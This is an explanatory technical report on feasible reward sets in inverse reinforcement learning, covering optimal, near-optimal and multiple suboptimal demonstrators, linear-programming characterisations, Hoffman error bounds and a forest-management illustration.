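# Feasible reward sets when demonstrators are suboptimal or multiple experts disagree

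## What is a feasible reward set, and why does one optimal expert leave it so large?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can express in numbers, such as driving a racing car. An analyst can use the recovered reward function to explain the demonstrator's choices or to train another agent, perhaps in a different environment.

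Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and one line of work keeps all of them. The feasible reward set contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour, under a stated assumption about how good that behaviour is. The usual assumption is that the behaviour comes from one optimal expert. In this literature, an "expert" can be any observed demonstrator, skilled or not. Real demonstrators often act suboptimally, and they differ from one another. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep one optimal expert and add weaker ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Both papers start from the case of a single optimal expert.

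### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r assigns a number r(s,a) to every state-action pair. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much.

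A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

- The value V(s) is the return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the return when the agent starts in s, takes action a once, and then follows the policy.
- The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), how much better or worse action a is than following the policy from s.

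A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage, so that the agent cannot gain by deviating.

A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, normalised so that the entries sum to one. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and summing gives (1 − γ) times the return. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function.

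### The inverse problem

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form in 2000. Given an MDP without its reward function and an expert's policy, the task is to find a reward function under which that policy is optimal. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

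Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for the simplest case, where the reward R depends on the state alone and the expert always takes action a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state i and every other action a,

(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the expert's value in each state. The bracket in front is the difference between the transition probabilities under a₁ and under a. So the condition requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Each inequality is linear in R, and R = 0 satisfies all of them.

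Ng and Russell described the set of solutions only implicitly, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out, and they went on to choose one member of it. Two decades later Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, made the set itself the object of study. A reward belongs to it if and only if the expert's policy is optimal under that reward. Equivalently, every action the expert plays has an advantage of zero, and every action the expert never plays has an advantage of zero or less. (An analyst who lets the expert fall slightly short of optimal gets a larger set.)

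The smallest example has one decision and two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, and the choice has no effect on what happens afterwards. Poiani and colleagues use a version of this example, and this report uses it throughout. The possible reward pairs fill a unit square. If an optimal expert takes action 1, we can conclude only that r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves a triangle covering half the square. That triangle includes (1, 0), where the choice matters a great deal, (0.51, 0.50), where it hardly matters, and (0.5, 0.5), where it doesn't matter at all.

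### Two parts of a feasible reward

The main tool in this literature is a formula that generates every feasible reward and nothing else. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2021 that a reward is feasible if and only if one can write it as

r = −ζ (only on actions the expert never takes) + (E − γP)V,

where ζ(s,a) is zero or positive and V is any function of states. Written out for one state-action pair, the second part is V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

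The formula follows from the definitions. An action's value Q(s,a) is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Q(s,a) also equals the advantage plus V(s). The immediate reward is therefore the advantage plus V(s), minus γ times the expected value of the next state. For an optimal expert, the advantage is zero on the actions it plays and −ζ on the rest. So V is the expert's own value function, and ζ is the action loss, meaning how much the expert would lose by deviating once to an action it never takes.

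The second part, the shaping component, adds V(s) to the reward in each state and subtracts the discounted V of the next state. Along any path, each subtraction cancels the V added at the next step, so only V of the starting state remains. Every policy gains that same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the two-action example, V is r₁ and the action loss is ζ = r₁ − r₂, so raising both rewards by 0.1 raises V by 0.1 and leaves ζ unchanged.

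Observing one optimal expert leaves as many unknown numbers in the reward function as there were before. With S states and A actions, a reward function consists of S × A numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the 2021 formula leaves the S values of V free and requires only that the S × (A − 1) action losses not be negative. Adding these, a count derived here from the formula, gives S × A unknowns again. With ten states and four actions, the analyst still has 40 unknown numbers after observing the expert, though 30 of them cannot be negative. Poiani and colleagues note that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the only general upper bound on an action loss is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

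The feasible set can be tiny by volume. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies (4¹⁰), and almost every reward makes exactly one of them optimal. The policies' feasible sets therefore divide the space of bounded rewards with almost no overlap, and the average set fills about a millionth of it, which is also a derived figure. The set is still large in the sense that it leaves open how much a mistake matters. One optimal expert can rule out nearly all rewards, but the remaining ones include some that make a mistake disastrous and some that make it harmless.

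If an optimal expert sometimes takes action 1 and sometimes action 2, both must be equally good, so the feasible set shrinks from the triangle to its edge, r₁ = r₂. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) notes that the set depends on which actions the expert plays, not how often. A 99-to-1 split therefore produces the same feasible set as an even split.

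### The geometric picture

Kim and colleagues use an equivalent geometric description, in which an occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid but in more dimensions. Two kinds of linear constraints define this polytope. Frequencies cannot be negative, and the discounted flow into each state must match the flow out. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

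A reward function is a direction in the same space, and an optimal policy corresponds to a point of the polytope that lies furthest in that direction. The inverse problem starts from the expert's point d_E and looks for every direction in which it is furthest. These directions form the normal cone at d_E, the set of rewards r that satisfy r · (d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every reachable d. At a sharp corner the cone is wide, because the direction can tilt a long way before another corner becomes the furthest point. On an edge or a face there is less room to tilt, which is why a mixing expert leaves a thinner set.

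In the two-action example, the polytope is a line segment from "always action 1" to "always action 2". The expert is at the first end, so the feasible rewards are the directions that do not point towards the second end, which are those with r₁ ≥ r₂. Adding the same amount to both rewards moves the reward vector perpendicular to the segment, so it raises the return at both ends equally. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) states that, in general, shaping directions are perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures.

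The two central papers define the set slightly differently. Poiani and colleagues let each reward range from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state-action pairs to sum to one, which removes the freedom to rescale a reward. This reduces the two-action square to the line r₁ + r₂ = 1, and the optimal expert again leaves half of it feasible. Poiani and colleagues also require the expert to be optimal from every state, whereas the normal cone concerns only the return from the given starting distribution. The cone therefore doesn't restrict what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches. If the expert visits every state, the two conditions agree.

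### Rewards that fit everything

Suppose every action in every state earns the same reward c. Then every policy earns the same return, so any expert is optimal, including one who acts at random. Such a reward is therefore uninformative about the expert's behaviour. In the 2021 formula, it corresponds to setting all action losses to zero and V to c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

Constant rewards are the simplest uninformative rewards, but not the only ones. Setting every action loss to zero and choosing any V gives a reward under which the choice of actions makes no difference to the return, even though the reward may be high in some states and low in others. In the two-action example, the uninformative rewards are the diagonal r₁ = r₂, which is one edge of the triangle. Rewards just inside that edge are barely more informative, since they favour the expert's action only slightly.

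Uninformative rewards, under which all behaviour is optimal, are easy to overlook. Komanduru and Honorio sort inverse problems into three classes, and in one of them R = 0 is the only reward that fits. A short derivation shows that this class is empty, because any constant R satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities with both sides equal to zero. The transition probabilities of any two actions each sum to one, so the difference between them gives zero when applied to a constant. Watching more good behaviour in the same environment doesn't rule out an uninformative reward, so excluding it takes some further criterion.

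### Why keep the whole set?

For most of the field's history, researchers applied such a criterion immediately and returned a single reward. Ng and Russell's linear programme maximises the margin between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty for large rewards. Later methods maximised the margin over rival policies or chose the maximum-entropy behaviour (the most random behaviour consistent with the data). These rules are reasonable, but the demonstrations do not justify them. Suppose the true rewards in the two-action example are 0.60 and 0.55. A margin rule with a mild penalty returns (1, 0), which overstates the difference between the actions twentyfold.

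An analyst who keeps the whole set can separate what the behaviour implies from what the selection rule adds. Metelli and colleagues gave this as their reason in the 2021 paper. They wanted to know how errors in the data affect the recovered reward, and the answer would otherwise have depended on the algorithm. The set is also convenient to work with because it is convex and linear inequalities describe it, so an analyst can add each new piece of evidence as a few more inequalities. Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the approach as postponing the selection of a reward and thereby getting round the ambiguity. The second claim is less certain than the first, because anyone who wants to train an agent must still choose a reward in the end.

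The choice matters most when the environment changes. If the example had a third action, an optimal expert who takes action 1 would provide no evidence about whether action 2 beats action 3. In a new environment where action 1 is unavailable, some feasible rewards would make action 2 optimal and others action 3, even though all of them explain the original behaviour perfectly. Metelli and colleagues trace the problem to the unknown action losses, because an observer can conclude that a played action is optimal but cannot judge how bad the others are.

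A stronger assumption about behaviour would supply the missing sizes. Cao and colleagues study experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. Such an expert takes better actions more often, so the action frequencies make the reward identifiable up to shaping. In the two-action example, with the bonus at its standard weight, a 60-to-40 split implies that r₁ exceeds r₂ by about 0.41. If the expert maximises reward alone, the same split implies that they are equal. These conclusions differ only because the assumed models of the expert differ, so the data cannot determine which is right. Kim and colleagues bound how far each expert falls short of the optimum without assuming a model of how the shortfall comes about.

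## How does the set grow when the expert is only nearly optimal?

An expert's suboptimality gap is the return of the best policy minus the return of the expert's policy, under a given reward. An optimal expert has a gap of zero. An analyst who doubts that the expert is optimal can instead declare an upper limit ε on the gap and keep every reward that respects it:

R(ε) = { r : max r · d − r · d_E ≤ ε }.

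Here d_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and the maximum runs over the occupancy measures d of all policies. Kim and colleagues use this definition for each of their experts. The analyst must supply ε, which is a separate problem. Setting ε = 0 gives the set for an optimal expert, called the exact set below.

The relaxed sets are nested, because a reward with a gap of 0.1 also has a gap of at most 0.5. Each reward enters the set when ε reaches that reward's gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then r · d does too, since it is a weighted average of rewards. No gap can then exceed 1, so the set for a declared bound of 1 contains every reward.

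In the two-action example, the expert takes action 1. The gap is r₂ − r₁ if action 2 pays more, and zero otherwise. The relaxed set therefore excludes only the rewards with r₂ > r₁ + ε, which form a triangle in one corner of the unit square with two sides of length 1 − ε. The surviving area is

1 − (1 − ε)²/2,

which is 0.5 at ε = 0, 0.595 at ε = 0.1 and 0.875 at ε = 0.5. The set grows fastest at the start. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.095 to the area, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.005.

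The set can grow much faster in larger problems. Suppose the agent faces one of ten separate two-action decisions, each with probability one tenth, and the expert takes action 1 in all of them. The exact set fills about 0.1% (1/1024) of the space of rewards. At ε = 0.1 the relaxed set fills about 19%, a figure derived here from the definition. The relaxed set is this large because the bound limits only the average shortfall over the ten decisions, and a reward drawn at random produces an average shortfall of about 0.17, not far above the limit of 0.1.

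*Reward Compatibility* (2025) grades rewards by the gap. In its example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. The exact set excludes both, but their gaps are 0.01 and 1, so the first explains the choice far better.

The same framework lets the analyst specify a range for the gap, from L to U. Setting L = 0 gives the relaxed set again. Setting L above 0 assumes that the expert is suboptimal, so it removes every reward under which the expert is optimal, including constant rewards. The set is convex when there is only an upper limit, but a positive L can make it nonconvex. For example, if an expert picks two actions equally often, the gap is half the difference between their rewards. Requiring a gap of at least 0.1 then leaves two separate triangles, one on each side of the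 diagonal, and no single system of linear inequalities describes both.

### The linear programme

The definition compares the expert with every other policy. Checking the deterministic policies is enough, but the earlier example with ten states and four actions has about a million of them. Linear-programming duality replaces these million inequalities with 41, plus the limits on the rewards. The derivation, which Kim and colleagues give in full, has four steps.

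1. Write the search for the best policy as a linear programme: maximise r · d subject to Md = (1 − γ)μ₀ and d ≥ 0. Here μ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and the matrix M encodes the polytope's flow constraints.

2. Write down its dual, a second linear programme with one unknown v(s) per state: minimise (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv subject to Mᵀv ≥ r. For a single state-action pair, the constraint is v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′). So v(s) must be at least as large as the reward for any action plus the discounted v of wherever that action leads.

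3. Observe that any such v limits what every policy can earn. For any reachable d, r · d ≤ (Mᵀv) · d = v · (Md) = (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv. This is weak duality.

4. Use strong duality, the theorem that the two programmes have the same optimal value. The smallest limit from step 3 therefore equals the best achievable return, and the optimal value function attains it.

A reward r thus belongs to the relaxed set if and only if some v satisfies

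Mᵀv ≥ r and (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv − rᵀd_E ≤ ε.

If such a v exists, then by step 3 no policy beats the expert by more than ε. Conversely, if the gap is at most ε, the optimal value function is a suitable v by step 4. In the two-action example, nothing follows the decision, so the conditions reduce to v ≥ r₁, v ≥ r₂ and v − r₁ ≤ ε. Eliminating v leaves r₂ − r₁ ≤ ε, as before.

The unknowns r and v enter only linearly, so a standard solver can test whether a reward belongs to the set or search the set for the reward that maximises some linear objective. The ten-state problem has 50 unknowns, 40 for the reward and 10 for v. (Each further expert adds one inequality.)

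The relaxation goes back to a version for recorded data by Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. They assume that the analyst must estimate both the expert's occupancy measure and the transition probabilities from a fixed collection of trajectories. At an exact optimum, the two programmes have equal values. Kim, Zhang and colleagues let the values differ by up to a slack ε_g, which plays the role of ε, because estimation errors can make the true reward fail the exact equality and because rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal are also of interest. A separate slack, ε_x, loosens the flow constraints, because the expert's own occupancy measure might otherwise violate the estimated constraints.

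The framework's main guarantee is that, for any reward in the estimated set, the expert's true gap is, with high probability, at most the tolerance ε_g plus two error terms. The first comes from cutting trajectories off after H steps and shrinks exponentially in H. The second comes from sampling and shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of trajectories. The guarantee compares the expert only with policies that visit each of the expert's state-action pairs at most B times as often as the expert does. Raising B covers more policies but increases the error.

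Kim and colleagues also tested two values of ε_g in 2024, on random environments with ten states and two actions, where one action always earned 1.0 and the other 0.9. They ran 200 trials at each sample size and measured how far the best behaviour under the recovered reward was from the best behaviour under the true one. The smaller tolerance, 0.001/√N, where N is the number of trajectories, gave better results than 0.01/√N. With 100 trajectories, the two tolerances are 0.0001 and 0.001, which are tiny compared with the 0.1 lost by always taking the worse action. They also shrink towards zero as data accumulate, whereas a lasting lack of skill would not. The experiment therefore supports keeping the allowance for sampling noise small, but it provides little evidence about how to handle a persistently suboptimal expert.

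### Occasional mistakes

The linear programme also shows how the 2021 formula for feasible rewards changes. Define ζ as the slack Mᵀv − r, which is never negative. Since Md_E = (1 − γ)μ₀, a short derivation turns the two conditions into

r = −ζ + (E − γP)v, with Σ d_E(s,a)ζ(s,a) ≤ ε.

When v is the optimal value function, ζ(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once instead of the best action. If the expert is optimal, this loss must be zero for every action it takes. A nearly optimal expert can take actions with positive loss, as long as the average loss, weighted by how often it takes each action, is at most ε. An action that makes up 1% of the expert's discounted behaviour can therefore have a loss of up to 100ε.

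So the relaxed set, unlike the exact set, depends on how often the expert plays each action. For an expert with a 99-to-1 split between actions 1 and 2, the exact set is the line r₁ = r₂, which has no area. At ε = 0.01, the relaxed set covers 51% of the square, because the analyst can now treat action 2 as an occasional slip. With an even split, it covers only about 4%. (These areas are also derived here.)

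A small positive ε can be a more sensible assumption than zero, even for a highly skilled expert. If we assume exact optimality, even one slip in a hundred forces us to conclude that the slip lost no expected reward. The relaxed set avoids that conclusion but leaves the reward much more ambiguous.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The two central papers measure the gap differently. Kim and colleagues average it over the starting states and normalise it. Write V* for the best achievable value in each state and V_E for the expert's value. Their condition is then

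(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s)[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ ε.

Poiani and colleagues require V*(s) − V_E(s) ≤ ξ in every state s, without the factor 1 − γ. They apply this condition to weaker experts observed alongside an optimal one, but it also works for an expert observed alone.

The factor comes from adding up discounted rewards. A reward of 1 at every step totals 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The unnormalised gap measures the total loss and can be as large as this sum, so a bound of ξ ≥ 1/(1 − γ) excludes nothing, as Poiani and colleagues note. The normalised gap measures the average loss per step. At γ = 0.9, an expert who loses 0.1 at every step has a total loss of 1 and an average loss of 0.1, as does an expert who loses 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards.

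A bound of ξ in every state always implies an averaged bound of ε = (1 − γ)ξ. Converting in the other direction is much less useful, because the average can be small even when the loss in one state is large. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, an averaged bound of 0.1 implies only a bound of ξ = 10 in every state, which is no restriction.

In the example with ten separate decisions, nothing follows each decision, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) does not apply and only the averaging matters. A bound of 0.1 on the average gap leaves about 19% of the rewards, while a bound of 0.1 in every state leaves 0.595 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The stricter condition also requires more knowledge. A racing team can learn something about the average gap by comparing a driver's average results with the best possible ones. To bound the gap in every state, the team would have to know how well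 the driver would do from any position on the track, including ones the driver never reaches.

### Fixing the scale of the reward

Doubling a reward doubles the expert's suboptimality gap but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A bound of 0.1 on the gap therefore has no meaning until the analyst fixes the scale of the reward, because any reward would satisfy the bound after division by a large enough number. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) likewise concludes that comparisons between rewards are fair only after the analyst rescales each gap to match the scale of its reward. It also discusses a measure of compatibility that does not depend on scale.

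Requiring the rewards to sum to one fixes the units, and Kim and colleagues point out that bounds declared on any other scale need converting. If 40 state-action pairs have rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0.5, the rewards sum to 20, so a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.005 once they are rescaled to sum to one. An analyst who kept 0.1 would set a bound twenty times too loose. In the 2024 framework, where rewards run from −1 to 1, the gap can reach 2, so a bound of 1 no longer admits every reward.

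The share of rewards that remain feasible also depends on the choice of scale. In the two-action example, this share is (1 + ε)/2 on the line r₁ + r₂ = 1, which gives 0.55 at ε = 0.1 and 0.75 at ε = 0.5. On the unit square, the shares were 0.595 and 0.875. Because they depend on the normalisation as well as the expert, these shares are useful for comparing sets only under the same normalisation.

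Even with the scale fixed, mixing any reward r with a constant reward shrinks its gap without changing how it ranks policies. If r has weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture's gap is λ times that of r. For example, (0, 1) favours action 2 as strongly as possible and has a gap of 1. Mixing one part of it with nine parts of (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.45, 0.55), which still favours action 2 but has a gap of 0.1. Both rewards sum to one, so the normalisation allows both.

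An optimal expert rules out every reward under which another policy is strictly better, but a single expert with a declared suboptimality bound ε > 0 rules out only those under which another policy is better by more than ε. Scaling a reward down shrinks the differences in value between policies without changing their ranking, so every possible ranking remains feasible for any positive ε.

### How far the new rewards lie from the exact set

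The share of surviving rewards can jump, as it did for the expert with a 99-to-1 split. To bound how far the newly admitted rewards are from the exact set, Kim and colleagues use a theorem that Hoffman published in 1952. As *Complexity of Error Bounds for Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) restates it, the distance from a point to the solutions of a system of linear inequalities is at most a constant times the amount by which the point violates the system.

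This theorem applies to the exact set because, within the chosen normalisation, that set is defined by the inequalities r · (d − d_E) ≤ 0, one for each corner d of the polytope. The expert's gap is the largest violation of these inequalities. Therefore, for some constant C, every reward in the relaxed set is within Cε of some reward in the exact set, where distance is the largest change to any single entry of the reward. Kim and colleagues apply the bound to an optimal expert whom the analyst never observes, but their argument also works for one observed expert.

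In the two-action example, C is 1/2. The reward (0.4, 0.5) has a gap of 0.1, and moving each entry by 0.05 turns it into (0.45, 0.45), which is in the exact set. C can be much larger when a decision is rare. Suppose the same expert faces this decision in only 1% of episodes and has no other choices to make. The reward (0, 1) then has an averaged gap of 0.01, but reaching the exact set still requires changing each entry by 0.5, so C is at least 50.

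Randomisation has a similar effect. For the expert with a 99-to-1 split, (1, 0) has a gap of 0.01 and is also 0.5 away from the exact set, so C is again at least 50. If the expert took the rarer action one time in a thousand, C would be at least 500. Kim and colleagues' statement that the constant depends only on the environment therefore needs to be restricted to deterministic experts. An environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the analyst can take the largest of their constants, but no single constant covers every possible split for experts who randomise.

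Calculating C is hard in general. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, give a formula for the smallest valid constant, including a version that treats simple limits on each entry separately. The formula takes a maximum over many groups of inequalities, so any one group gives a lower bound on the constant, but an upper bound has to hold for all of them. Peña and colleagues call even approximate computation notoriously difficult, and *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) still describes exact calculation as a significant difficulty. In the ten-state problem, the system has about a million inequalities, one for each deterministic policy. Hoffman's theorem guarantees that the distance grows at most in proportion to ε, but it rarely gives the analyst a usable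 number.

A reward can be close to the exact set and still lead to different behaviour. The reward (0.50, 0.51) is only 0.005 from the exact set, but an agent trained on it takes action 2. If the true reward is (1, 0), that agent gets none of the reward the expert earned.

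## What do weaker experts add when an optimal one is also observed?

An optimal expert's behaviour limits the feasible rewards to the exact set, and observing weaker experts as well can only remove rewards from that set. With a single expert, by contrast, a bound above zero on the suboptimality gap gives a larger feasible set than assuming the expert is optimal.

Poiani and colleagues study this combination. They have in mind a racing company that employs professional drivers, test drivers and young drivers from a development programme. The company wants to know the professionals' reward function, but it can also record the others and has some idea of how much worse they are. In the formal problem, the analyst has the policy of one optimal expert, the policies of n weaker experts, and a declared bound ξ_i for each weaker expert i. A reward between 0 and 1 is feasible if it meets two conditions:

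1. The optimal expert's policy is optimal under that reward.
2. For every weaker expert i and every state s, V*(s) − V_i(s) ≤ ξ_i.

Here V* is the optimal expert's value and V_i is the weaker expert's. The bound can be a crude overestimate, and the analyst can sometimes derive it from known differences between the experts' environments, discount factors or policies.

Observing an optimal expert makes the second condition easy to check, because the analyst already knows a best policy. The difference in value between two fixed policies is linear in the reward, so each weaker expert adds one linear inequality per state. Without an optimal expert, the best policy depends on the candidate reward, which is why the linear programme of Kim and colleagues needs the extra unknowns v.

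### The two-action example

Suppose the optimal expert takes action 1 and a weaker expert takes action 2. The first choice implies r₁ ≥ r₂, and the declared bound implies r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. Together they give

0 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ,

which is a strip along the diagonal of the unit square. Its area is 1/2 − (1 − ξ)²/2. The weaker expert therefore reduces the feasible area from 0.5 to 0.375 at ξ = 0.5, the case that Poiani and colleagues plot, and to 0.095 at ξ = 0.1.

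The weaker expert rules out the rewards with the largest differences between the two options, including (1, 0). When the true rewards were 0.60 and 0.55, a margin rule returned (1, 0), which overstated the difference twentyfold. Observing a weaker expert known to be at most 0.1 below optimal rules out (1, 0), and the remaining rewards overstate the difference at most twofold.

### Limits on the action losses

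The 2021 formula splits every feasible reward into action losses and a shaping component. The main theorem of Poiani and colleagues keeps this formula and adds limits on the action losses. A reward between 0 and 1 is feasible if and only if one can write it as

r = −ζ (only on actions the optimal expert never takes) + (E − γP)V

with ζ ≥ 0, and, for every weaker expert i and every starting state s′,

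Σ_s N_i(s′,s) Σ_a π_i(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ_i.

The inner sum runs over the actions the optimal expert never takes in state s. N_i(s′,s) is the expected discounted number of times expert i visits s after starting in s′. These counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), whereas the entries of an occupancy measure add up to one.

The left-hand side equals the value the weaker expert loses by following its own policy from s′.

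1. By the formula, the expected reward at step t is V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) − ζ(s_t,a_t), where ζ is zero for any action the optimal expert also takes.
2. Multiply by γᵗ and add up the steps. The shaping terms cancel along the path, leaving only V(s′) and the discounted action losses.
3. V(s′) is the optimal expert's value, so the weaker expert's shortfall is the discounted sum of its action losses.

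This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves in the same way and credits to Kakade and Langford (2002). The lemma expresses the difference in value between any two policies in terms of the advantages of one, averaged over the states and actions the other visits.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, with γ = 0.9, and neither choice affects what comes next. The weaker expert makes the wrong choice both times, losing ζ₁ on the first decision and ζ₂ on the second. The theorem requires ζ₂ ≤ ξ starting from the second decision and ζ₁ + 0.9ζ₂ ≤ ξ starting from the first, so a larger ζ₂ lowers the maximum possible ζ₁. With ξ = 0.5, for example, both losses cannot be 0.5, because the total discounted loss would be 0.95.

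The new constraints are linear in ζ, so a computer can check them quickly. With ten states and three weaker experts, there are 30 constraints. Metelli, one of the paper's authors, presents the result as a much smaller feasible set that remains convex.

### The cap on a single action loss

The theorem limits weighted sums of action losses, but it also implies a separate cap on each loss. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the inequality still holds if we drop all the terms except one. This leaves N_i(s′,s) π_i(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ_i. Dividing by the weight, and remembering that no action loss can exceed 1/(1 − γ), gives

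ζ(s,a) ≤ min { ξ_i / [N_i(s′,s) π_i(a|s)], 1/(1 − γ) }.

The analyst can use whichever weaker expert and starting state give the lowest cap, as long as that expert sometimes takes action a in state s. The best starting state is always s itself, because an expert who starts elsewhere reaches s later or not at all, so its discounted number of visits to s cannot be higher.

An expert who starts in s visits it at least once, so N_i(s,s) is at least 1. If the weaker expert always takes action a in state s, then π_i(a|s) = 1 and the cap simplifies to

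ζ(s,a) ≤ min { ξ_i, 1/(1 − γ) }.

The cap is even lower if the expert keeps returning to s. Suppose there is only one state, and the expert faces the same two-action decision at every step, with γ = 0.9. The discounted number of visits is 10, so a bound of ξ = 0.5 implies that each mistake loses at most 0.05 in reward.

The cap is higher if the expert makes the mistake only occasionally. In the two-action example, if a weaker expert always takes action 2, a bound of 0.1 caps r₁ − r₂ at 0.1. If the expert takes action 2 one time in ten, the same bound gives a cap of 1, which excludes nothing.

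A rare mistake can still be informative if the bound is accurate. If the true difference between the rewards is 0.05, the expert who errs one time in ten has a true gap of 0.005. Using that gap as the bound and dividing by 0.1 caps the difference at 0.05, its true value. But the division also multiplies any error in the bound by ten, so a bound of 0.015 would raise the cap to 0.15.

The separate caps are simpler than the full theorem but also weaker. In the example with two decisions in a row, each loss is capped at ξ, so the caps allow both losses to equal ξ, which the theorem forbids. Only 55% of the pairs of losses that respect the caps also satisfy the theorem, a figure derived here.

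### When a weaker expert helps

Poiani and colleagues give two cases in which weaker experts add nothing. In the first, they behave exactly like the optimal expert, so their value equals the optimal expert's under every reward. In the second, every declared bound is at least 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible gap in value. A smaller bound can also be uninformative in a particular problem. In the two-action example, the rewards cannot differ by more than 1, so any bound of 1 or more makes the weaker expert uninformative, whatever the discount factor.

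Most experts fall between these extremes, agreeing with the optimal expert in some states but not others. A weaker expert provides evidence only about actions it takes that the optimal expert doesn't. In the problem with ten states and four actions, a deterministic weaker expert can cap at most one unknown action loss per state, or ten of the 30. Three such experts could cap all 30, but only if they take three different actions in every state. If two of them always take the same actions, the one with the larger bound adds nothing.

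Even a partial set of caps can help when the environment changes. Take the earlier case with a third action, in which action 1 becomes unavailable. If a weaker expert takes action 2, its bound implies r₂ ≥ r₁ − ξ, while the optimal expert's choice implies r₃ ≤ r₁. Action 2 is therefore at most ξ worse than action 3. At ξ = 0.1, action 3 beats action 2 under about 9% of the feasible rewards, down from half with the optimal expert alone. (Both results are derivations from the theorem.)

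Poiani and colleagues conclude that weaker experts shrink the set most when they behave very differently from the optimal expert and have small bounds. The reduction can be very large in bigger problems. In the earlier example with ten separate decisions, suppose the optimal expert always takes action 1, while a weaker expert always takes action 2 and has a bound of 0.1 in each state. The remaining share for each decision falls from 0.5 to 0.095, so only about one in 16 million of the optimal expert's feasible rewards remains. If the bound of 0.1 applied only to the average gap over the ten decisions, as in Kim and colleagues' definition, roughly one in ten thousand would remain. These figures were also calculated for this report.

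However, the true reward determines whether such an expert can exist. An expert can behave very differently and still have a small gap only if its unusual choices cost little. If the true reward is (1, 0), an expert who takes action 2 has a gap of 1, so any correct bound is at least 1 and excludes nothing. Weaker experts can therefore show that a mistake is cheap, but an upper bound on their gap can never show that a mistake is expensive. (If the analyst knows a lower limit on the gap instead, very weak experts become the most informative.)

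### The forest-management test

Poiani and colleagues illustrate the caps with a forest-management problem that has ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Pymdptoolbox's *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox* defines the problem as a manager's yearly choice between waiting and cutting, with states that represent the forest's age. Waiting lets the forest grow one state older unless a fire returns it to the youngest state, which happens with a default probability of 0.1 each year. Cutting also returns it to the youngest state. By default, waiting gives a reward of 4 in the oldest state and 0 elsewhere, while cutting gives 2 in the oldest state, 1 in the intermediate states and 0 in the youngest.

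Poiani and colleagues obtained experts of different skill by running policy iteration, which starts with some policy, calculates its value in each state, switches to better actions and repeats until the policy stops changing. They treated the final policy as the optimal expert and the earlier ones as weaker experts. They set each weaker expert's bound to its largest gap in any state under the true reward and plotted the cap on each action loss. In many state-action pairs, the cap was far below 10, the general limit at this discount factor. When they repeated the calculation 20 times with estimated transition probabilities and policies, the average caps were almost the same.

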